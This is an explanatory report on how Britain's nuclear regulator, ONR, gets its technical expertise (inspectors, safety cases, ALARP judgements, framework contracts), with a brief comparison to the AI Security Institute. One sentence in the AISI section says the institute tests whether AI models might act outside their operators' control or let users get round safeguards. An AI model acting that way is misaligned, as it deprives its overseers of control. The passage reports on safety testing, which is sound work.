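# How the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation gets its technical expertise, compared with the AI Security Institute

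## How nuclear safety is regulated in Britain and who supplies the expertise

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear safety, civil nuclear security and safeguards in Great Britain. Safeguards are the accounting that lets international inspectors confirm that no civil nuclear material has gone into weapons. According to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the sites it regulates include working reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, sites being decommissioned and some defence sites. ONR has been a statutory public corporation outside any government department since 2014.

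Regulating nuclear safety requires people who understand reactor physics, ageing steel and how operators make mistakes. ONR employs most of these people as inspectors and buys a little extra work from consultancies and laboratories. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a much younger body that tests AI models, also relies on its own staff, but it is part of a government department and is not a regulator. In both fields, the company being examined usually knows its own technology better than any outsider, and the state needs a way to judge what the company tells it.

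### The safety case

The organisation that runs a nuclear plant is legally responsible for keeping it safe. ONR uses the term "dutyholder" for any organisation with legal safety duties that ONR enforces. A dutyholder with a nuclear site licence is a licensee. Each licence has 36 conditions, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Condition 23 requires a licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to ONR's guidance on safety cases. Other conditions require the licensee to review and reassess its safety cases periodically.

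A safety case is the dutyholder's documented argument, with evidence, that a plant or activity is safe. ONR uses the term for both the whole body of documents and any part the dutyholder submits. The licensee must show that an operation is safe and identify the limits within which it stays safe.

ONR's inspectors then assess the argument by checking a sample of it. Its *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors reissued in October 2025, recommends sampling in proportion to the risk. Even choosing the sample takes expertise, since an inspector who does not know where such arguments tend to be weak will look in the wrong place.

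ONR uses the assessment to decide whether an activity can go ahead. A company may obtain a site licence well before it plans to build, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). Before it starts construction that matters to nuclear safety, which typically begins with the first structural concrete, it needs an adequate pre-construction safety report and, where ONR has specified this, ONR's permission. ONR can refuse permission, and at an operating plant it can use its legal powers to compel improvements or stop an activity.

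*Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's reply to an independent taskforce on nuclear regulation, describes safety cases as excessively detailed. It calls for concise statements that dutyholders own and understand, in place of documents that consultancies write "to tick boxes for regulators". Reliance on consultancies is perhaps a bigger problem than length, because the licensee's staff who answer an inspector's questions may not understand the argument that the licensee has bought.

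### Goals instead of a rulebook

Britain's central safety duties are goal-setting. A goal-setting duty describes the required outcome in words, usually with a test of reasonableness, and leaves the dutyholder to choose the method. A prescriptive duty instead fixes a definite objective, such as a numerical dose limit, or the means of reaching it. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and inspectors usually call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

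The meaning of those words comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. In the passage reproduced in guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator, the court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An employer may leave out a safety measure only when the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. ONR reduces the test to asking what more the dutyholder could do and why it should not do it. Whether the dutyholder can afford the measure does not count.

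To see how the weighing works, suppose a licensee estimates that a certain accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year and would do £2 billion of harm, counting deaths, injuries, clean-up and damage to the local economy. The expected harm is £2 billion divided by 10,000, or £200,000 a year. A second cooling pump would halve the chance of the accident, which would reduce the expected harm by £100,000 a year, or £2 million over the plant's remaining 20 years without discounting future sums. The pump costs £5 million.

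An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the pump, because it costs two and a half times what it saves. ALARP gives extra weight to safety, but no statute or court ruling sets how much. ONR cites figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. For risks to workers, he thought a dutyholder should spend up to three times the benefit. For risks to the public, he suggested about two times where the risk is low and around ten times where it is higher. The licensee may decline the pump at a factor of two, which requires it to spend up to £4 million, but must fit it at a factor of ten, which raises the limit to £20 million.

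The inputs matter as much as the factor. If the accident is five times rarer than the licensee estimated, the pump's benefit over the 20 years is only £400,000, and even a factor of ten gives a ceiling of £4 million, below the £5 million cost. The cost can be wrong too. If £2 million of it is income lost during a shutdown that would have happened anyway, ONR does not accept that part, so the cost falls to £3 million and the pump is required even at a factor of two. A licensee might also argue that the plant will close in four years, which again cuts the benefit to £400,000. ONR may accept this argument if the closing date is irrevocable and, typically, no more than ten years away.

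ONR treats ALARP as mainly a qualitative judgement and does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as sufficient proof. In familiar situations its inspectors start from "relevant good practice", meaning the controls that normally reduce a risk to ALARP in similar circumstances. A dutyholder that follows such practice has usually done enough, though it may do something else if it can show an equivalent result. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that ONR has restated in a new policy that good practice is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed by law. For a novel design or an unusual fault, there may be little established practice to consult, so the inspector has to go back to the underlying physics and engineering.

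By contrast, Britain's rule for where a reactor may stand has a fixed pass mark. *Too Close To Home* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the test. Planners count the people living in one-kilometre bands out to 30 kilometres from the site, divide the bands into 30-degree slices and weight each count by the dose that people there might receive in an accident. Every resulting figure must be less than one. Writing the test required detailed knowledge of how radioactive iodine disperses, but applying it takes population data and arithmetic.

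Regulating by fixed rules needs expertise mainly from the people who draft them. Goal-setting regulation also needs expertise at each decision, because someone must judge whether the dutyholder has considered the right options, whether its estimates of accident frequency are credible and whether a practice from one plant suits another. ONR has nine numerical targets for risk, each with an upper level and a lower objective, but a plant that meets every upper level may still not have reduced its risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

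American regulation has relied more on fixed requirements than British regulation has, but the difference is one of degree. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would allow more risk-informed alternatives to those requirements.

Britain is also revising its own test. The taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon, which had proposed a nearly identical test, quotes that passage with approval. In March 2026 the UK government chose instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and aimed to finalise the change before the end of the year. The trade union Prospect replied to the taskforce that ALARP "is not an exact science" and that ministers still had to explain what proportionality would mean in practice.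 A statutory definition could settle the choice between a factor of two and a factor of ten, but inspectors would still have to judge whether the accident frequency was right, and in the pump example that estimate was enough to reverse the answer.

### Where a regulator's expertise comes from

The dutyholder chooses the models and assumptions in its safety case and pays for any improvements the case shows are necessary, so its estimates can be biased in its own favour even if it is honest. A regulator that relied on the dutyholder for its understanding of the plant could check the arithmetic in the safety case but not the inputs.

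The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards national regulators use as a reference, holds that a regulator must be competent to be independent. Its guide on the organisation and staffing of regulators recommends that they have enough in-house expertise to assess what applicants, operators and advisers submit. The guide also accepts that a regulator may need outside help when work arrives unexpectedly, when a single project needs a rare skill, or when it wants a second opinion.

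Buying help safely also requires knowledge, and the IAEA calls a buyer with that knowledge an "intelligent customer". Under its definition, the regulator's staff know enough to identify a problem, decide whether to seek outside assistance, supervise the work, and understand, evaluate and use the result. The regulator remains responsible for the decision. *The “Intelligent Customer”*, on the practitioners' site Human Factors 101, credits ONR with developing the idea, which applies equally to a licensee that hires contractors.

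In the pump example, ONR might order a confirmatory analysis, which is an independent calculation of how often the accident would occur, to check the licensee's own figure. As an intelligent customer, it would have to define the question, notice if the contractor had borrowed the licensee's assumptions, and decide what to do if the two answers differed. The IAEA advises regulators not to steer the expert towards a preferred result, and to record how they dealt with differing professional views. It also advises them to examine the contractor's other clients. This matters because the industry has few specialists, and the firm best able to check a reactor calculation may have done similar work for the reactor's designer.

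A regulator can obtain its expertise by employing it, by relying on a standing expert body or by contracting it from laboratories.

ONR gets its expertise mainly by employing experts directly. The inspectors who assess a safety case work for the organisation that makes the decision, and ONR can apply what they learn at one site to the next. But it has to compete with industry for scarce people, and the UK government concedes that pay for specialised regulatory roles has not kept pace with the skill they demand.

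Germany keeps much of its expertise in the Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a non-profit company. GRS is a technical support organisation, a standing expert body that analyses safety questions for a nuclear regulator. France had a similar body, the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), until it merged into the regulator in January 2025. Such a body can maintain computer codes and research teams that a regulator might struggle to justify alone, but it needs its own protection against conflicts of interest. ETSON (2013), the European network of these organisations, bars an expert body from work that would lead it to assess itself.

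The NRC contracts much of its specialist analysis to national laboratories such as Sandia and Oak Ridge, which have large computing and experimental facilities. These laboratories belong to the US Department of Energy, which also promotes nuclear power. The IAEA lists close links to a promoter of nuclear technology as a possible source of conflict of interest, so the arrangement depends heavily on the NRC's ability to question the results.

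In practice, regulators combine the three approaches. ONR orders outside calculations and advice under framework contracts, and the NRC has a large in-house technical staff. The French merger made a support organisation's specialists employees of the regulator. The IAEA advised in an earlier guide, since superseded, that a regulator should have at least adequate core competence in every core regulatory function, because otherwise it can neither frame a request for advice nor act on the reply.

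AISI, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, has a narrower job. Its staff test advanced AI models, sometimes before release, to find out whether they could help someone mount a cyber attack or make a chemical or biological weapon, whether they might act outside their operators' control, and how easily users can get round their safeguards. AISI is not a regulator. It does not issue licences and cannot forbid a release, and developers give it access to their models by agreement. British law does not oblige AI developers to submit safety cases to AISI, so it has to produce much of its evidence through its own testing, whereas an ONR inspector starts from the dutyholder's safety case.

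## The inspectors ONR employs

ONR spends most of its money on its own staff. In 2025/26 it employed an average of 658 full-time equivalents, ten fewer than the year before. Their pay, pensions and social security contributions cost £76.5 million, or about 72% of ONR's reported operating costs of £105.6 million. This was an average of about £116,000 per full-time equivalent. Outside technical support cost £3.6 million. Median pay was £87,184, which is high for a public body and probably reflects the number of experienced engineers and scientists it employs.

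Some of the 658 work in finance, personnel or computing and do not assess reactors. In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, the government said that 408 of ONR's 671 employees at the time (61%) were nuclear inspectors who had previously worked in the industry. The total number of inspectors may be higher, because this figure excludes inspectors without previous industry experience.

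About 6.1% of ONR's staff, or roughly 40 people, left during 2025/26, mainly through retirement or resignation. ONR said the departures caused no concern about capacity, and it was reducing its workforce anyway, sooner than it had forecast. But departing employees take some of their expertise with them, and ONR lists the loss of knowledge among its strategic risks. It has no central store for what its staff have learned, and they record it inconsistently. ONR is still working to fix both problems.

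### Site inspectors and specialists

A site inspector monitors a particular site, checks that the licensee complies with its licence and is usually the licensee's first contact at ONR. A specialist inspector assesses technical arguments within one discipline, often for several sites. The jobs overlap. ONR's *Help shape the safe future of the UK’s nuclear industry*, an advertisement for specialists in human factors (how equipment, procedures and working conditions affect the mistakes people make), lists both assessing complex submissions and inspecting nuclear facilities as part of the work.

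The specialist disciplines ONR lists include civil, chemical and mechanical engineering, radiological protection, human factors, emergency preparedness, protective security and cyber security. ONR also has a fault analysis profession, whose members examine how a plant could fail and how often.

ONR organises these specialists as a matrix. Each belongs to a professional group but works on sites and projects that other parts of ONR run. A fault analyst might spend the spring on an operating power station and the autumn on a new reactor design, so neither project has to employ its own fault analyst.

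Inspectors typically start at Band 3, below principal and superintending inspectors. Many already have long experience when ONR recruits them. An ONR advertisement, *Nuclear Safety Inspector*, offered between £83,292 and £100,032 for a specialist in probabilistic safety analysis (the calculation of how likely accidents are). ONR also trains nuclear engineering degree apprentices, so it can recruit people who have not worked for a dutyholder first.

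Experienced engineers still have to learn how to regulate. ONR runs a development programme for Band 3 inspectors and has revised its competence framework for regulators. In 2025/26, 95% of all employees attended at least one instructor-led course, and 89% of those attending agreed that such courses would be useful in their daily work. Attendance and satisfaction are weak evidence of whether an inspector can find the flaw in a safety case. ONR had not yet finished an organisation-wide analysis of what its staff need to learn.

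ONR decides where inspectors should spend their time by giving each site a routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention level. In 2025/26 it moved Hartlepool, an ageing nuclear power station run by EDF, to the highest level after a long shutdown of both reactors slowed the station's improvement plan and the number of reportable events rose. ONR moved Devonport Royal Dockyard down to routine attention after its safety performance improved.

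### Warrants and the Chief Nuclear Inspector

ONR gives each inspector a warrant, a written appointment under the Energy Act 2013 that sets out the powers the inspector may use. A warranted inspector can enter premises at any reasonable time, or at any hour if the situation may be dangerous. The inspector can also take measurements, photographs and samples, inspect and copy documents, and require people to answer questions.

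Inspectors can also issue an improvement notice, which requires a dutyholder that is breaking the law to put the problem right by a set date. If an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury, they can issue a prohibition notice to stop it, immediately if necessary. The dutyholder can appeal against either notice to a tribunal. ONR can prosecute in England and Wales, but in Scotland the public prosecutor decides whether to prosecute. ONR recovers the cost of most of its work from the industry, but it cannot do this for prosecutions, so a ring-fenced government grant pays for them.

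Some of the information behind these actions comes from whistleblowers. ONR closed 19 such cases in 2025/26. Two led to enforcement action and one to an investigation that ended in a prosecution, but 13 required no regulatory action.

ONR relies more on the site licence than on notices for routine control. It can set a hold point, a stage that the licensee may not pass until ONR agrees. During 2025/26 its inspectors assessed an updated safety case on weight loss in Hartlepool's graphite core. They were satisfied, and ONR lifted a hold point so that the station could raise the limit on how far it burns its fuel and therefore run for longer.

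The Chief Nuclear Inspector, a statutory role, heads this system and delegates regulatory authority to the inspectors below. Mike Finnerty has held the post since July 2025 and is also ONR's chief executive. According to *Deputy Chief Nuclear Inspector*, ONR's job description for a post it recently brought back, the directors of regulation report to the deputy, who reports to the Chief Nuclear Inspector. An inspector therefore answers for regulatory decisions, which makes it harder for managers without technical knowledge to override a specialist.

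### How an inspector assesses a submission

To see how an assessment works, suppose the licensee sends ONR a safety case arguing that the station can keep running without the £5 million cooling pump from the earlier example, because the pump would prevent only £2 million of expected harm.

The inspector responsible for the project first decides which specialists should look at it. A fault analyst is an obvious choice, because the argument depends on how often the accident would happen. A mechanical engineer might check the estimated cost of installing the pump.

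The fault analyst then chooses what to sample, using two sets of published guidance. The Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) describe what an inspector should expect a good safety case to show. Technical Assessment Guides (TAGs) give more detail on particular subjects. Both are written for inspectors and do not set legal requirements for dutyholders. In this case the analyst might check where the licensee found its failure rates, and whether it considered that a single event, such as a flood, could disable both the existing pump and its backup.

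The analyst then queries the licensee's figures. Suppose the analyst finds that the licensee took its failure rate from a database of newer pumps, and asks for the station's own maintenance records. Using those records, the licensee recalculates the chance of the accident as 1 in 4,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000. The expected harm rises from £200,000 to £500,000 a year, so halving it would now save £250,000 a year, or £5 million over 20 years. The pump costs no more than the harm it would prevent, so the licensee can no longer claim that the cost is disproportionate, whatever weight ONR gives to safety.

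The analyst records the sample, the queries, the answers and a recommendation in an assessment report, which another inspector reviews. The project inspector brings together the reports from each discipline, and an inspector with delegated authority decides whether to allow continued operation, attach conditions or refuse. If the specialists still doubted the frequency after the licensee's reply, ONR could order a confirmatory analysis.

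### Why ONR samples

A regulator that repeated every calculation would need roughly as many specialists as the industry it regulates. If a safety case took 30 people one year to write, redoing it would cost ONR about £3.5 million at its average staff cost, almost as much as it spent on outside technical support in 2025/26. Three specialists reviewing a sample of it for four months each would cost about £116,000. ONR recovers most of its costs by charging dutyholders for its inspectors' time, so a full re-analysis would also make the licensee pay twice for the same work.

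Checking only a sample saves work, but an inspector can miss an error outside it. If a safety case contains 200 claims, one of them seriously wrong, and an inspector has time to check 20, a random choice gives a one in ten chance of finding the error. If experience allows the inspector to narrow the search to the 40 most doubtful claims, and the wrong one is among them, the chance rises to one in two. The main economic argument for paying experienced inspectors well is that they are more likely to find errors in a small sample.

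Sampling also tests how careful the licensee has been. If an inspector checks 20 of 200 claims and finds several careless errors, ONR has reason to doubt the other 180 and can ask the licensee to redo the work, so the licensee bears the cost of its own poor safety case. A clean sample gives weaker assurance, especially against a rare and unfamiliar error that neither the licensee's analysts nor the inspector would think to look for.

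ONR chooses which inspections to do in a similar way. At the 12 former Magnox power stations (Britain's first generation of commercial reactors), industrial accidents are now a greater danger than nuclear ones, so inspectors are focusing on the licence conditions that matter most during decommissioning.

### What the IAEA's reviewers found

Governments can invite the IAEA to send a team of experienced regulators from other countries to examine their own regulators, in what it calls an Integrated Regulatory Review Service mission. A mission in October 2019 covered all the UK bodies that regulate work with ionising radiation. The IAEA reported that their strengths included the competence of their staff and their extensive guidance for dutyholders.

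The mission identified one good practice, the matrix structure, and made seven recommendations and five suggestions for ONR alone, according to ONR's *IAEA Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions to the United Kingdom*. The UK government's response to the findings, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission 2019*, highlighted the reviewers' view that the matrix allocates staff effectively and improves hiring, training and planning.

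A follow-up team returned in 2024. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* reports that the team closed 19 of the 24 recommendations and 10 of the 19 suggestions that the first mission had made to the UK as a whole. It also added four recommendations and two suggestions. The IAEA (2024) identified the recruitment and retention of regulatory specialists and inspectors as one area for improvement. This finding covered the UK's regulators together, so it does not show how serious the problem was at ONR.

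ONR has since produced a workforce development plan and begun forecasting its staffing needs, starting with operational inspection. It also acknowledges a skills shortage across the nuclear sector. Reviewers from other regulators are well placed to judge whether an inspectorate is competent, but they may be less likely to ask whether it demands too much, because they do similar work.

### The 2025 review's criticisms

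The economist John Fingleton asked that question when he led the government's independent taskforce on nuclear regulation. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) said the nuclear sector had an excellent safety record and expert, independent regulators. He also concluded that regulators and dutyholders often spend far more on reducing risk than the law requires.

He thinks part of the trouble is that Britain has too few experienced people to deliver and regulate the nuclear programmes it plans. Inexperience can make people overly cautious, since someone who is unsure whether a departure from normal practice is safe will tend to insist on normal practice. More people alone would not solve this, because the workforce also lacks depth and breadth of experience.

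Fingleton argued that guidance for inspectors had become, in practice, a rulebook for industry. Designers treat the SAPs and TAGs as requirements because following them seems the easiest way to get approval. Each new plant can then set a higher standard for the next, even when the risk has not changed. The numerical targets in the SAPs have a similar effect. Once a risk is below a target's lower objective, inspectors need not normally press for further reductions, but they and the dutyholders have come to treat the objective as a requirement. ONR noted that it had lowered some objectives although estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

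Fingleton's clearest example comes from ONR's assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, designed by Hitachi-GE. The reactor's spent fuel pool is high in the building, as is normal for boiling water reactors. Some inspectors challenged this arrangement by citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. They proposed alternatives including a ramp, one version of which would have needed a 230-metre-long structure. He judged the alternatives grossly disproportionate and said that some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

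The same design also gained costly air filters that reduced emissions by an amount equal to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Fingleton used this case to illustrate how dutyholders often add a safety measure because they expect arguing with ONR to take more effort. In another case, a dutyholder rejected modular manufacturing because it thought the regulator would object, but the regulator told the taskforce that it had not been asked. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

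These cases show that excessive caution happens, but not how often. The taskforce did not publish the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, and the government had asked it for radical reform. The lifting case can also be read more favourably to ONR, since its inspectors raised a concern, tested the alternatives and gave way. They would have done better to recognise sooner that a limit suited to Sizewell B did not suit a boiling water reactor, which is a matter of technical judgement.

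Fingleton recommended that the government, rather than ONR, should define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. Ministers would then direct ONR to treat risks at or below a "broadly acceptable" level as already ALARP, unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. He also wanted ONR to review its numerical targets and make clear that the SAPs and TAGs are guidance for inspectors. These changes would leave individual inspectors with fewer judgements to make about small risks.

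ONR (2025) welcomed the findings. It has since used artificial intelligence to help simplify its inspection and assessment guides, cutting their length by an average of 36%, and has drafted a revision of the SAPs. Shorter guides may be easier to use, but designers can still treat them as rulebooks. After the taskforce's criticism, ONR also conceded that it had not yet fully put into practice its policy of concentrating on the greatest risks.

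The government said in March 2026 that it would implement the review's recommendations by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A catalyst for change*. Fingleton had wanted the definition of tolerable risk and the revised guidance by June 2026. In July, ONR was still waiting for a government panel on tolerable risk to report before consulting the public on the new SAPs.

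### Hiring from the industry it regulates

An inspector who has run a reactor control room or written safety cases knows where the weak points tend to be. People with this experience mostly work for a few dutyholders and their contractors, so ONR has to recruit from the companies it regulates. An inspector may then have to assess a former employer or the work of former colleagues, and may hope to return to the industry.

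The obvious danger is that an inspector will favour a former employer. ONR requires board members to declare conflicts of interest and keeps a register of gifts and hospitality offered to staff, but neither measure deals with this problem. It needs its own rule, such as barring new recruits from assessing their old company's work for a period. The assessment process gives some protection, because specialists from several disciplines may examine a submission, a colleague reviews each report, and the inspector must give written reasons for a recommendation.

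Shared assumptions may be harder to guard against. An inspector who learned the same methods at the same company as a licensee's engineer may accept an assumption that an outsider would question, even without wanting to be lenient. A colleague with the same background may not notice either. The 2025 review described ONR as too demanding more often than too soft, but shared habits could contribute to that as well, if engineers on both sides have learned to treat the same targets as compulsory.

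ONR also recruits from other high-hazard industries, which brings in people with different habits, though they know less about reactors at first.

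## The framework contracts for outside technical work

ONR spent £3.6 million on outside technical support in 2025/26, about 3.5% of its operating expenditure, and £2.6 million on research. Together these came to about 8% of what it spent on its own staff.

ONR buys most of its technical services through a framework agreement, according to its *Technical Services Framework*. In a framework, a buyer chooses suppliers and settles prices and terms once, then orders individual jobs from them over several years. ONR has called its agreement both the Technical Services Framework and the Technical Support Framework (TSF). It also buys some expertise separately, such as through a tender for a seismologist to join an expert panel on earthquake hazards.

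### How a framework works

ONR divides the work into lots, which are groups of related subjects, and companies can bid for one or several. Each bidder describes its expertise and offers a rate for each grade of staff, and ONR gives places on the framework to the bidders with the highest scores.

In the 2026 competition, ONR gave 80% of the marks for quality, which covered technical ability, social value (wider benefits to society) and a presentation or interview, and 20% for the bidders' rates (ONR, 2026). If quality and price were each scored out of 100, a bidder 10 points ahead on quality would outrank a cheaper rival 35 points ahead on price.

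A place on the framework does not guarantee work. ONR orders each job through a separate contract under the framework's terms, known as a call-off contract. Under the 2026 framework, suppliers must compete again in a "mini-competition" for any job that ONR expects to cost more than £150,000 excluding VAT. For smaller jobs, ONR can invite expressions of interest or ask for quotes.

Suppose ONR doubts the licensee's estimate of how often an accident would happen without the second cooling pump, and ONR's own fault analysts are busy. To arrange a call-off, an inspector writes a specification of the question and ONR sends it to the suppliers in the fault analysis lot. Interested suppliers declare any conflict of interest and propose a method. If the best proposal needs 40 days from a mid-grade analyst and 10 from a more senior one, the job would cost about £49,000 including VAT at the average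 rates in the 2022 framework, assuming those rates are daily.

ONR's *Call Off Contract*, the standard form for the 2018 framework, offers a choice between a fixed price and day rates with a cap. Under a cap, the contractor must warn ONR when it has used 80% of the money. If ONR capped the pump job at £50,000, the warning would come at £40,000, and ONR could then approve more money, narrow the question or end the contract with 30 days' notice. The contractor has to keep timesheets, which ONR can ask to see.

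The inspector still has to judge whether the contractor's answer changes the decision. Suppose the contractor estimates the chance of the accident at 1 in 5,000 a year, while the licensee's corrected figure was 1 in 4,000. The £5 million pump would then prevent £4 million of harm over 20 years instead of £5 million, and ONR would still require it even at a factor of two. But if the contractor's estimate were 1 in 20,000, the pump would prevent only £1 million of harm, and the licensee could decline to install it at a factor of two, though not at a factor of ten. The inspector would then have to find out why the calculations differed before relying on either.

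### The 2018 framework

In October 2018 ONR replaced its framework of 28 suppliers with six main contractors, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulator appoints technical support providers*. Wood, the engineering company Tractebel and the German technical support organisation GRS won places in one lot, which covered reactor physics and fault studies. Wood, Atkins, Frazer-Nash and TÜV SÜD won places in a second lot, which covered all other subjects. The contractors could bring in other companies, and TÜV SÜD's alliance included Altran, Arup, CRA and GRS.

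Setting up the framework took about 18 months. ONR expected it to let small jobs start faster and reduce the risk that contractors would be unavailable. The drawback was that, for the next four years, other companies could normally work for ONR only through one of the six on the framework.

Eight companies bid for each lot, according to ONR (2022). By 27 January 2022, ONR had awarded 74 contracts worth £12.7 million including VAT. GRS won 86% of the contract value in the reactor physics and fault studies lot. In the other lot, TÜV SÜD's consortium won 45% and Frazer-Nash 39%.

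ONR's *FOI202201045* lists 25 contracts concerning the UK HPR1000, a Chinese-designed reactor that ONR was then assessing. They came to about £9.2 million, or 72% of the total for all the contracts listed. ONR also spent about £217,000 on four technical seminars about lead-cooled, sodium-cooled and high-temperature gas-cooled reactors. Britain had no working reactors of these types, so ONR was presumably preparing its inspectors for designs that companies might submit later.

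### The 2022 framework

The next framework began in November 2022 with three lots and seven main contractors, which ONR calls prime contractors. ONR's *New Technical Services Framework* lists the prime contractors and describes a second tier of companies that could work under them. Eight second-tier companies supported the civil engineering lot, 45 supported the specialist engineering lot, and none supported the lot for reactor physics and fault studies.

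*Provision of a Technical Services Framework for the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (ONR, 2022) gives the framework an estimated value of £18 million excluding VAT over four years. By 1 December 2025, ONR had awarded 40 contracts under it worth £8.39 million including VAT, an average of about £210,000 each, according to figures it released under freedom of information law (ONR, 2026).

| Prime contractor | Lots | Contracts | Share of value | Approximate value, including VAT |
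|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRS | Reactor physics and fault studies | 4 | 31.3% | £2.63m |
| Frazer-Nash | Specialist engineering | 13 | 20.5% | £1.72m |
| Arup | Civil engineering and external hazards | 6 | 18.0% | £1.51m |
| TÜV SÜD | Specialist engineering | 7 | 15.9% | £1.33m |
| Mott MacDonald | Civil engineering and external hazards | 3 | 5.6% | £0.47m |
| ESRC | All three | 5 | 5.3% | £0.45m |
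| Tractebel | Reactor physics and fault studies | 2 | 3.3% | £0.28m |

External hazards are threats from outside the plant, such as earthquakes, floods and aircraft crashes. Energy, Safety and Risk Consultants (ESRC) held Wood's places in 2018, later traded as Jacobs and now trades as Amentum. It had a place in every lot but won no work in civil engineering.

The average of £210,000 is misleading because one order was much larger than the rest. ONR's *FOI202512054* (2026) lists a £1.56 million order, excluding VAT, for GRS to carry out confirmatory analysis of the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor (SMR), a compact design meant for factory production. That order made up 22% of the value of all 40 contracts, half of which were worth £104,000 or less. It was also the main reason GRS won 89% of the value in its lot, although GRS won three of the other six contracts in the lot too.

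After 37 of the 48 months, the 40 contracts were worth about £7.0 million excluding VAT, or 39% of the £18 million estimate. The estimate did not commit ONR to spend the money, but the gap shows how hard it is to predict how much outside help a regulator will need. ONR also overestimated its annual spending on technical support for 2025/26, when it planned to spend £8.0 million and spent £3.6 million.

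ONR attributed the shortfall to the timing of its design assessments, the kind of advice those assessments needed, and its use of its own staff instead. It said the effect on the assessments was minimal. That reflects well on its staff, but suggests that ONR needed some of the planned contracts less than it had thought.

Demand varies with the number of reactor designs ONR is assessing. Eleven of the 40 contracts, with 53% of the total value, concerned designs by Rolls-Royce SMR, GE Vernova Hitachi and Holtec. Technical support cost £2.9 million in 2021/22, fell to £1.0 million the next year, after the HPR1000 assessment ended, and then rose each year to £3.6 million. Research spending was steadier, at £2.4 million to £3.2 million a year. These annual costs do not match the value of the contracts awarded each year because some contracts run for several years, including one for research on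 fires that ends in March 2029.

An uneven workload is a good reason to use contractors. If ONR had hired permanent employees for all the work in its 2025/26 budget, it would have had to pay them even when the work did not arrive. The £4.4 million it did not spend would pay for about 38 people at its average staff cost.

### What an outside specialist costs

ONR groups contractors' staff into seven grades, and the rates rise with the grade. These were the average rates in the 2022 framework, including VAT:

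| Grade | Reactor physics and fault studies | Civil engineering and external hazards | Specialist engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £430 | £383 | £562 |
| 2 | £696 | £579 | £786 |
| 3 | £821 | £782 | £1,020 |
| 4 | £917 | £947 | £1,248 |
| 5 | £1,044 | £1,201 | £1,486 |
| 6 | £1,215 | £1,501 | £1,817 |
| 7 | £1,327 | £1,720 | £1,918 |

ONR did not state a unit of time when it released these figures. They are probably daily rates, because the 2018 call-off form has a table of day rates for each grade of staff.

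An ONR employee costs an average of about £116,000 a year. That would pay for about 114 days' work from a contractor's grade 3 specialist engineer at £1,020 a day, or about 60 days from a grade 7 engineer at £1,918. If ONR needs a skill for less time than that each year, a contractor is cheaper at these rates. The calculation makes employment look slightly cheaper than it is, because it leaves out offices, computers and training. But it also leaves out the value of the knowledge that stays at ONR when an employee finishes a piece of work, and that a contractor would take to the next customer.

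Rates for reactor physics and fault studies hardly changed between the two frameworks. The average for grade 7 went from £1,333 in 2018 to £1,327 in 2022, and the average for grade 4 went from £914 to £917. The other subjects are harder to compare because ONR divided them differently.

### What ONR buys

ONR uses the framework to add capacity, bring in rare skills and get access to software and models that it does not keep itself. Its largest purchase of modelling is the GRS analysis of the Rolls-Royce design. It also bought a smaller £213,000 calculation from GRS for Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset, to check the licensee's analysis of a leak in the reactor's cooling system.

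Some contracts cover skills that ONR needs only occasionally, so it would make little sense to employ someone for them. One £27,700 contract with Mott MacDonald was for an engineer with a particular certificate in earthquake protection, who would help ONR's inspectors observe EDF's checks at its power stations. Arup's £44,750 review of extreme climate change scenarios is another example.

Capacity contracts are closer to ordinary staffing. For £137,000, TÜV SÜD provided a cyber security specialist who was embedded in ONR's assessment of the GE Vernova Hitachi reactor. Arup's support on the civil engineering of the Rolls-Royce design cost £706,000 over nearly two years. These contractors may do much of what an inspector does. In the 2022 tender notice, ONR asked suppliers of fault studies to review safety cases against its own Safety Assessment Principles and Technical Assessment Guides.

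ONR also buys training and help with its own guidance. Frazer-Nash coached inspectors in human factors for £95,000, and TÜV SÜD drafted guidance on electronic procedures for £68,000. The largest specialist engineering contract, at £358,000, went to TÜV SÜD for information and strategic advice on how ONR could regulate digital technology.

The last of these contracts fits less well with the idea of an intelligent customer, because a regulator that needs advice on how to regulate a technology may struggle to tell whether the advice is good. ONR does not depend wholly on contractors here, since it ran its own trials of AI in 2025/26, but it has fewer years of experience in digital technology than in reactor physics or structural engineering.

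ONR has even contracted out the role of intelligent customer. Three contracts with Frazer-Nash, worth £177,000 in total, were for "an Intelligent Customer" to oversee the development of a human factors training pathway for the nuclear industry. The risk was small because the work involved no decision about plant safety. Doing the same for a confirmatory analysis would be more serious, because nobody on ONR's staff would then be responsible for understanding the result.

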